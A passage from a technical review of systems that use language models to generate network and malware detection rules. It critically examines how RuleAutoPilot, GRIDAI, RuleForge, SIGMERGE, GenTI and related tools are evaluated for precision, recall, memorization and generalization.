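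Family labels are also unreliable. RuleAutoPilot's corpus lists Lumma, LummaC, LummaC2 and LummaStealer as four families, which are probably names for one program. In *False positive 2035595* on the Emerging Threats forum, erik4711 reported that an expert-written rule named after AsyncRAT and zgRAT typically fired on a third program, PureRAT. The ruleset's staff first replied that the rule was meant to be broad, then renamed it after PureRAT. Some of the "other-family" matches in the test may therefore be correct detections under the wrong name.

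### Malware newer than the model

To check whether the model was recalling published rules, Rehman and colleagues tested it on 1,116 captures of malware that appeared after June 2024, when the model's training data ends. RuleAutoPilot scored 0.533 on these captures, compared with 0.54 overall. The researchers concluded that the rules came from reasoning about the traffic rather than from recall.

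The similarity of the two scores is weak evidence because the newer captures make up 86% of the corpus and so largely determine the overall score. It is more useful to compare the newer captures with the other 180, whose average works out at about 0.58, so the model did slightly better on older malware. It may have recalled something about those samples, or they may have been easier.

New samples can also trigger old rules. The newer captures triggered 480 different ET Open rules, but only 214 were written after June 2024. The other 266 were already public, so the model could have seen them in training. A stricter test would use only captures whose expert rules are all newer than the model.

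Even so, given this result, memorization probably doesn't explain most of the score. The capture contains the domains and web addresses, so the model can copy them directly. Prior knowledge would mainly help it judge which of those names is suspicious.

### The model and the program around it

Rehman and colleagues also wanted to know how much of the rules' quality came from the language model and how much from the scaffold, the program that decides what the model sees and what happens to its output. They compared RuleAutoPilot with three general-purpose coding agents on 200 captures. They also wrote a simple script that used no model and turned every indicator it found into a rule. To keep the comparison fair, they tested every system's rules on the same 600 harmless captures and removed any rule that fired.

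| System | Model | Precision | Recall | Score | Flows flagged for each one ET Open flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RuleAutoPilot | Claude Opus 5 | 0.618 | 0.830 | 0.656 | 1.49 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 0.536 | 0.967 | 0.623 | 10.99 |
| RuleAutoPilot | gpt-oss-120b | 0.523 | 0.610 | 0.524 | 1.17 |
| OpenClaw | gpt-oss-120b | 0.379 | 0.575 | 0.416 | 2.07 |
| Hermes Agent | gpt-oss-120b | 0.355 | 0.575 | 0.400 | 2.50 |
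| Script | none | 0.130 | 0.809 | 0.195 | 8.18 |

The script wrote 31 rules per capture on average. It had higher recall than any system using gpt-oss-120b, but its precision was very low. Choosing which indicators to use is harder than copying them. The script's rules had also passed the harmless-traffic check, so passing it does not show that a rule's indicators were well chosen.

RuleAutoPilot with gpt-oss-120b produced no rules for 42 of the 200 captures, usually because the model had classified every flow as background. Each of these captures counted as zero. Its precision on the other 158 captures was 0.662.

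In the researchers' figures, the model matters at least as much as the scaffold, although they describe the scaffold as the main source of quality. With gpt-oss-120b, RuleAutoPilot's scaffold scored 0.108 to 0.124 higher than the general-purpose ones, but with Claude Opus 5 its advantage was only 0.033. Replacing gpt-oss-120b with Claude Opus 5 inside RuleAutoPilot raised the score by 0.132. In a separate test on 100 captures, replacing gpt-oss-120b with GPT-5.5 raised the score from 0.561 to 0.701.

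The case for the scaffold is stronger on efficiency and false alarms. With the same Claude model, RuleAutoPilot processed about a fortieth as much text per capture as Claude Code. Claude Code flagged nearly everything that ET Open did, but it flagged about eleven flows for each one on ET Open's list, which could overwhelm an analyst.

These comparisons measure agreement with ET Open on the source captures. The researchers ran the family test with gpt-oss-120b, so the higher scores of the stronger models don't show that their rules generalize better.

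### What the rules looked for

Encryption limits the features a rule can match, because it hides the content of messages but usually leaves domain names visible. RuleAutoPilot scored 0.614 on captures with mostly unencrypted traffic and 0.355 on those with mostly encrypted traffic. For 40 fully encrypted captures, it wrote 89 rules, of which 38 matched a name in a domain lookup and 26 matched the server name in an encrypted connection. So about 72% of the rules for these captures depended on a name that the malware's operator could change.

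Many expert rules do the same. Emerging Threats' *Ruleset Update Summary* (2026) for March 3 lists 32 new free rules, 28 of which each name one domain. The *Ruleset Update Summary* (2025) for September 4 includes two AsyncRAT rules for the same domain, one for the lookup and one for the encrypted connection. Two days of updates are too few to show what the whole ruleset contains, but larger studies found a similar emphasis.

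Vermeer, Van Eeten and Gañán (2022), in *Ruling the Rules*, examined 50 updates from each of two versions of ET Pro, the paid ruleset from the same publisher. All 100 updates added new threat intelligence, such as changed domains or addresses, and none simply made a rule more general. Teuwen and Zambon trained a tool to recognize rules that detect a proxy, something that accompanies malicious behavior but isn't a direct result of it. The tool classified 62% of the rules in ET Open and ET Pro as detecting a proxy. That figure is approximate, because in a hand-labelled set the tool found only 70% of such rules, and 81% of the rules it classified as detecting a proxy did detect one.

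Rules that name a domain can still be very useful. In the security center that Teuwen and Zambon studied, such rules helped detect 32 of 42 real incidents, though the largest customer favored them by mainly monitoring its domain-name servers. Rules no more than a week old helped detect seven incidents, four of them without any older rule contributing. This supports the case for a system that can write a rule as soon as a sample arrives, even if the rule soon stops working.

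But agreement with ET Open is not evidence that a rule detects behavior the malware depends on. Suppose an expert rule flags a lookup of the malware's current domain. A generated rule that names the same domain gets a perfect score. A second generated rule might detect a command that every copy of the malware must send after it connects. This rule scores zero because the command and the lookup are in different flows, even though it would keep working after the operator changed domains.

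Rehman and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and add that a generated rule cannot score higher than the expert rules even if it is more robust. Its score could also depend on which experts wrote the reference rules, because Vermeer and colleagues found almost no overlap in detection logic or indicators between the two commercial publishers' rulesets and one that a security company wrote for itself.

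Some expert rules are also impossible to reproduce from a capture alone. They match a fingerprint, a short code computed from the settings of an encrypted connection, and only outside information can link an unfamiliar fingerprint to malware. Rehman and colleagues give this as one reason 306 of the 1,296 captures scored zero.

### The check that RuleAutoPilot lacks

RuleAutoPilot does not test a rule on a held-out variant before accepting it. The system can reject a rule for being too broad or for not matching its own sample, but not for being too narrow. The researchers tested the rules on other samples from the same family only after the system had accepted them, so a poor result could not prompt a repair.

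The system has no information about a sample's family, so it can't choose a suitable variant by itself. An organization with several labelled samples could write the rule from one, use a second to reject or revise drafts that are too narrow, and keep a third for the final test. The samples should come from different servers and dates.

Rehman and colleagues also exclude adversaries who study RuleAutoPilot and adapt their malware's traffic to avoid its rules. Malware operators change servers anyway, and the family test doesn't measure how long the rules keep working after they do. Replaying each rule on captures from later months would measure this. Giving the system counterexamples is another way to correct a rule before accepting it. In *Verification-Guided Specification Synthesis with Large Language Models for Intrusion Detection Rules*, Yamamoto and Katsurai (2026) do this for attacks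 on internet-connected devices.

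## Counterexamples, repair and threat reports: published ways to broaden language-model rules

RuleAutoPilot writes each rule from one capture, and its checks can't reject a rule for being too narrow. Other systems give the language model extra information that might help it write broader rules. Yamamoto and Katsurai supply harmless values to compare with the attack. *GRIDAI* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2025) supplies later samples of the same attack, and *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Security Attack Detectors Generated by LLMs* (Pasini, Kim and colleagues, 2024) supplies documentation about attack techniques. *RuleForge* (Garg, Hager and colleagues, 2026) starts from descriptions of software flaws, and *From Texts to Rules* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues) starts from threat reports, in which analysts describe how an intrusion unfolded. Hadi and colleagues train a model on many existing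 rules.

| Extra information | Work | Attacks in the main test | New variants tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless values | Yamamoto and Katsurai | The requests that produced the rules | No |
| Later samples of the attack | Li and colleagues | Separate samples from the same exercise | Yes, but only ones that expert rules already caught |
| Attack documentation, generated test cases | Pasini and colleagues | Held-out parts of two public datasets | Yes |
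| Flaw descriptions with example requests | Garg and colleagues | Model-written requests, then real web traffic | Partly |
| Threat reports, security knowledge bases | Cai and colleagues | Rewritten attack commands | Yes |
| About 200,000 existing rules | Hadi and colleagues | Separate captures of "unseen" attacks | Unclear |

### One loop with harmless counterexamples

Yamamoto and Katsurai begin with a single web request that attacks a device such as a router. A language model picks the parameter (a named field in the request) that the attack most likely uses. The model then receives the attack's value for that parameter, along with typical harmless values from public recordings of device traffic, and writes a specification, which is a short Python test that checks whether a value is malicious.

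The language model also writes a mock server, a small stand-in for the device, and the system tests the specification on it. The system checks that the server responds to the attack, that changing the parameter changes the server's behaviour, that the server's log shows it processing the parameter, and that harmless values don't satisfy the specification. Any failed check becomes a counterexample, and the model revises the specification. After 13 failed rounds, the system stops without producing a rule.

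Suppose a faulty smart lamp runs any command that follows a semicolon in its "name" parameter. The sample attack sends "lamp;restart", and the model's first specification is "contains a semicolon". One owner has named a lamp "hall;left", so the system returns this name as a counterexample, and the model changes the specification to "contains a semicolon followed by a command".

| Specification | Sample attack: "lamp;restart" | Harmless name: "hall;left" | New attack: "lamp;stop" |
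|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a semicolon | matches | flags by mistake | matches |
| Semicolon followed by a command | matches | ignores | matches |
| Is exactly "lamp;restart" | matches | ignores | misses |

The third specification would have passed the same checks as the second. A harmless counterexample can correct a specification that is too broad by showing what it should stop matching. A specification that matches only the sample has no harmless matches to remove, so correcting it requires a new attack that it misses, which the loop never supplies.

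The check that changes the parameter resembles the removal test for invariant content. But the language model was given the same request before it wrote the mock server, so the check tests the model's account of the flaw rather than the real device.

The final rule can also be narrower than the specification, because the system uses the specification only for checking. A fixed program builds the Suricata rule from the original request's method, path and parameter, plus conditions derived from the value in the sample. In the lamp example, the model may have worked out that any command after a semicolon is malicious, but the rule could still look for "restart".

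Yamamoto and Katsurai tested the system on 281 flaws, with one attack request for each. They rebuilt 245 of the requests by hand from public exploit code or security advisories. The rules detected 81.5% of the attacks and flagged none of 281 harmless messages. But the rules were tested on the same requests they were written from, so the researchers explain that the detection rate measures how often the system wrote a working rule, not how well the rules generalize. They leave testing on variants to future work.

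Without the loop, detection fell to 41.3%, but the false-positive rate stayed at zero. The loop therefore helped the system produce working rules, but this test can't show whether it made them more precise. The rules probably caused no false positives because each one names a specific page on a specific device, which traffic from other devices rarely contains. The test was also small, with 281 messages. If the true false-positive rate were 1%, the chance of seeing none would still be about 6%.

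For the remaining 18.5% of attacks, the system produced no rule. Flaws that let an attacker skip a login or read private information were the hardest, because requests that exploit them often look like ordinary ones. Polygraph and Hamsa failed for a similar reason on the image flaw that Van Gundy and colleagues studied.

### Repairing a rule when a variant arrives

GRIDAI uses new attacks to correct its rules. It runs its existing rules on each sample in turn. If none fires, a language model compares the sample with those rules and classifies it as a new attack or a variant of one that a rule already covers. For a new attack, the system writes several candidate rules, tests them on the sample and keeps the best. For a variant, it rewrites the existing rule, and the new version must fire on both the new sample and a stored sample of the old attack. If repeated repairs fail, it writes a separate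 rule.

Suppose GRIDAI has stored the rule "K and R and Monday" and then receives Tuesday's message. If the model classifies this message as the same attack, the repaired rule has to match both messages, so it can't require "Monday".

GRIDAI stores only one sample per rule, so a later repair could stop the rule from matching an earlier variant that is no longer stored. It also uses no harmless traffic when writing rules, so only the model's judgement prevents a repair from making a rule too broad.

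Li and colleagues tested GRIDAI on traffic from a cyber-defence exercise. They used 75 samples of 43 attack types to generate rules, then tested the rules on 216 other attack samples and more than 18,000 harmless ones. With GPT-4.1 as the language model, the rules detected 206 of the 216 attacks (95.4%) and raised no false alarms. Three generators that don't use language models, given at most four training samples per attack type, detected between 7 and 43 of the attacks.

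The researchers then removed one part of the system at a time:

| Version | Rules written | Attacks detected, of 216 | Duplicate alerts | Harmless samples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 27 | 206 | 12.7% | 0% |
| Without repair | 73 | 204 | 66.8% | 1.4% |
| Without stored samples | 47 | 187 | 14.2% | 0.9% |
| Without testing each rule | 43 | 156 | 12.8% | 0.1% |

Repair added only two detections. Without it, each detected attack triggered about three alerts on average, so two thirds of the alerts on attacks were duplicates. The rules written from single samples must therefore have already matched many of one another's variants. In this test, repair mainly reduced the size of the ruleset and the number of false alarms.

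The test samples were new, but Li and colleagues had selected all the attacks with Emerging Threats rules, so the test included no variants that those rules missed. The selection may also have made the test easier. Two of the Emerging Threats rules, written for different situations, look for the same string, "<?php", which marks the start of a web script. GRIDAI covered both kinds of attack with one rule. A rule that looks for this string will do well on samples selected by the same string, whether or not the attack needs it.

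Yamamoto and Katsurai later used a much smaller language model to run GRIDAI on their 281 requests, and the resulting rules detected 69.5% of these attacks. There was only one request per flaw, so GRIDAI had no variants to use for repairing rules. Many rules failed to fire because they contained the wrong string or searched the wrong part of the request. This is puzzling because GRIDAI is designed to test every rule on its sample before storing it.

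### Documentation and generated test cases

A language model can read about attack variants or generate its own, so a system doesn't have to wait for them to arrive. Pasini and colleagues tried both in 2024. Instead of signatures, their models wrote short Python functions that detect two common attacks on websites. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a script into a page that other people view. In SQL injection, an attacker's input changes the query that a website sends to its database.

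The researchers gave the models public documentation that lists known forms of each attack. They also had a model write 40 functions from the same prompt, generated labelled examples of attacks and harmless input, and kept the functions that did best on those examples. They then tested the functions on 5,291 strings for cross-site scripting and 7,946 for SQL injection, about half of them attacks. Their score, F2, gives recall more weight than precision:

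F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

| Average gain in F2, in percentage points | Cross-site scripting | SQL injection |
|---|---|---|
| From documentation | 17 | 7 |
| From choosing functions with generated examples | 37 | 6 |

The best functions scored 0.965 for cross-site scripting and 0.991 for SQL injection, close to the 0.998 and 0.993 of detectors trained on thousands of labelled attacks. But the researchers used real labelled attacks to choose the best model, settings and functions. When they used only generated examples to choose the function, and averaged over all models and settings, the scores were 0.809 and 0.787. Those scores are better estimates of what a defender without labelled attacks could expect.

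Pasini and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to rate the functions' robustness from 0 to 4. More than 95% of the ratings were 3 or 4, and they barely correlated with how well the functions performed. Running the functions on generated attacks was therefore much more informative than having a model read them. Sublime Security's brittleness score, which is also based on a rule's text, had the same weakness.

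### Rules from flaw reports and exploit code

The US National Vulnerability Database published more than 48,000 new flaws in 2025, far more than experts can write rules for. RuleForge, an internal system at Amazon Web Services, writes rules for web flaws from Nuclei templates. Nuclei is a public tool that scans websites for known flaws. Each template describes a flaw and gives example requests that exploit it.

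RuleForge writes five candidate rules for each flaw and can revise each one up to five times. A language model uses the template's examples to write ten test requests, seven malicious and three harmless, and a rule must classify at least eight correctly. This tolerance allows for mislabelled test requests, but it also lets a rule pass while missing two of the seven attacks. Because the test requests come from the same examples as the rule, they may share the same incidental features.

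RuleForge then asks a language model to estimate the probability that the rule misses malicious requests covered by the flaw description, and the probability that it targets a feature that merely correlates with the flaw. The second estimate is close to a test of whether the rule has memorized its samples. Garg and colleagues treat it as a question about false positives, which is only partly right, because relying on a correlated feature can also make a rule miss attacks. The rule "K and R and Monday", for example, misses attacks but raises no false alarms.

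They tested these estimates on 100 rules, counting a rule as good if more than 70% of the internet addresses whose requests it matched had a malicious reputation. A randomly chosen good rule scored higher than a randomly chosen bad one 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This criterion measures precision, so the result doesn't show whether the model can recognize a rule that is too narrow.

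In an experiment on 50 flaws, feedback from the estimates cut the number of false-positive rules by 67% and the number of rules that matched no traffic by 71%. The number of good rules stayed the same, so the feedback seems to have removed rules that matched nothing without turning them into useful ones.

Like Pasini and colleagues, the RuleForge team found general ratings useless. A model's confidence ratings for its own rules always fell between 0.7 and 0.9. Asking the model about specific problems worked better than asking whether a rule was correct.

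RuleForge also checks whether a rule is too narrow. It takes the rules that don't inspect the body of a request and runs them on a large sample of real web traffic. Each rule must match requests from at least 10 addresses and at most 500. Real attackers sent some of that traffic, so the lower limit can reject a rule that matches only its own example. But anyone can run Nuclei, so some of the matches may come from people using the same template that produced the rule.

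Garg and colleagues print a rule for a flaw that lets outsiders read files on a server through an add-on to Jira, a project-management program. The rule requires the exact path of the vulnerable page and the string "../../", which means "go up two folders". It doesn't name the file an attacker wants, so it is broader than the text of a single exploit. But a vulnerability-based signature would describe the flaw's actual condition, which is that the requested file lies outside the permitted folder, and this rule looks for a typical sign of that condition instead.

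Flaw reports without example requests are harder to turn into rules. In a trial on ten such reports, RuleForge wrote eight rules, and human reviewers considered four of them suitable, some only after minor changes or with low confidence. The reviewers most often rejected a rule because no web-traffic rule could have detected the flaw effectively.

*RuleXploit* (2025) describes a system that writes Suricata rules from exploit code. In the comparison by Yamamoto and Katsurai, its rules detected 72.7% of the 281 attacks and wrongly flagged 5.3% of the harmless messages. The rules often matched request patterns that were too general, and others missed the attack they were written to detect. Access to exploit code therefore didn't reliably help the model identify the condition that triggers the flaw.

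*FORGE* (2026) gives the rule writer more evidence by carrying out an exploit and recording every web request, command, file access and server response. The recording shows what the attack did to the server, which a capture of incoming traffic may not show. FORGE generates Sigma and Snort rules from this recording and validates them on the same recording, so the validation can't reveal whether the rules memorized surface features.

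### Commands from threat reports

Threat reports often contain the commands that intruders typed on compromised machines. Cai and colleagues built SIGMERGE to turn these commands into Sigma rules. More than 94% of the reports in their collection included complete commands. Reports were much less useful for YARA rules, which need details of a file's contents. The team examined 1,239 open-source YARA rules and found that the corresponding report contained all the necessary details for only two of them.

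SIGMERGE extracts the command and identifies the attack technique it belongs to. It then searches public knowledge bases for related weaknesses, attack patterns, defences and signs to monitor, and writes a description of the attack. Finally, it generates a rule using similar rules from the official Sigma repository. Its training data pairs each of those rules with several versions of the command that have the same effect, so the model can learn which parts of a command may vary.

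In one report, intruders removed part of Windows Defender with the command "Uninstall-WindowsFeature". SIGMERGE's rule also matches "Remove-WindowsFeature", which does the same thing. A generator that only compared samples would have needed an example of each. In another case, a rule based on a different tool's explanation of a command required the exact name of a temporary file, while SIGMERGE's rule matches any file in common temporary folders.

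Adding all four kinds of external knowledge raised the keyword score, which measures agreement between the strings in generated and expert rules, from 21.0% to 41.7%. Information on signs to monitor improved the overall quality score most, and descriptions of weaknesses improved it least.

The team reproduced the attacks from ten reports, and SIGMERGE's rules detected eight of them. One of the other two depended on a particular environment, and the team couldn't reproduce its command. SIGMERGE missed the other because the rule's conditions were too strict.

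They then tested the rules for these cases on 200 variants of the attack commands, which had the same effect but different wording or parameters, and on 600 harmless commands that resembled attacks. The rules missed 24 of the variants (12.0%) and flagged 43 of the harmless commands (7.17%). The variants directly test whether the rules generalize, while the harmless commands test whether they are too broad. The false-positive rate on ordinary logs would probably be much lower, because most commands don't resemble attacks.

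The 200 variants came from only ten cases, so one narrow rule could account for many of the misses. Cai and colleagues also used expert rules to decide which commands counted as attacks, so the test leaves out variants the experts overlooked. For a separate test on 153 rules, they kept the test rules out of the collection SIGMERGE consults. They don't describe the same precaution for the ten cases, so SIGMERGE may have had access to expert rules that already listed some of the alternatives.

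*FALCON* (2025) also works from threat intelligence. It generates Snort rules for network traffic and YARA rules for files, and checks them with built-in validators.

### What "unseen" means in GenTI

Hadi and colleagues trained a language model on about 150,000 network rules and 50,000 YARA rules, together with information about the attacks those rules detect. The resulting system, GenTI, writes a rule from an analyst's request and samples of malicious content. The paper reports that after this training, detection of unseen attacks rose from about 45% to 87.4% and the false-positive rate fell from 8.5% to 2.3%.

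The paper describes unseen attacks as patterns that were not explicitly present in the training rules. The test used a held-out set of captures, for which the paper cites the public website malware-traffic-analysis.net. The paper doesn't give the number of captures, their dates or their malware families, and it doesn't describe comparing these attacks with the training rules. As with RuleAutoPilot's newer captures, the model may already have been trained on expert rules for the same malware, because the training collection includes Emerging Threats rules.

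GenTI refines each rule until it fires on the malicious samples the system was given. The paper doesn't say where those samples came from. If they came from the test captures, the 87.4% measures how well the rules detect the material they were built from, as does the 81.5% that Yamamoto and Katsurai reported.

Near-copies could also have raised the scores for similarity to expert rules. Hadi and colleagues used 80% of the rules for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. They removed duplicates but describe no search for near-copies, such as the two AsyncRAT rules that Emerging Threats published for one domain. If each rule was assigned independently, the near-copy of a test rule had about an 80% chance of being in the training set. GenTI's rules agreed with the expert rules on 87.2% of the fields compared, and some of that agreement may come from such pairs.

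The text also gives two different figures for unseen attacks (87.4% and 88.4%) and two for known ones (98.2% and 94.2%), but these differences matter less than the missing definition. A clearer test would use only malware families that have no rule in the training collection.

### YARA rules for malicious files

*Automatically Generating Rules of Malicious Software Packages via Large Language Model* (2025) describes a system that wrote 452 YARA rules for detecting malicious packages (shared code that developers download and build into their own programs). About 80% of the rules detected fewer than ten packages each, while ten rules detected more than 100 each. As with ADÉ's narrow rules, a low count doesn't show that a rule memorized its samples. Testing for memorization would require held-out packages from the same campaign.

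Test methods can greatly affect how well YARA rules appear to perform. *AutoPYara* (2026) re-examined AutoYara, an earlier rule generator, and concluded that a flawed evaluation had inflated its reported performance. In realistic use, AutoYara's rules could do up to 76% worse than the best possible rules.

AutoPYara divides a malware family into groups of similar files before generating rules, and uses past VirusTotal data to choose the number of groups. This choice involves the same trade-off as Polygraph's clustering. The files in a large, varied group may share little that is distinctive, while those in a very small group may share many features that the next member of the family lacks.
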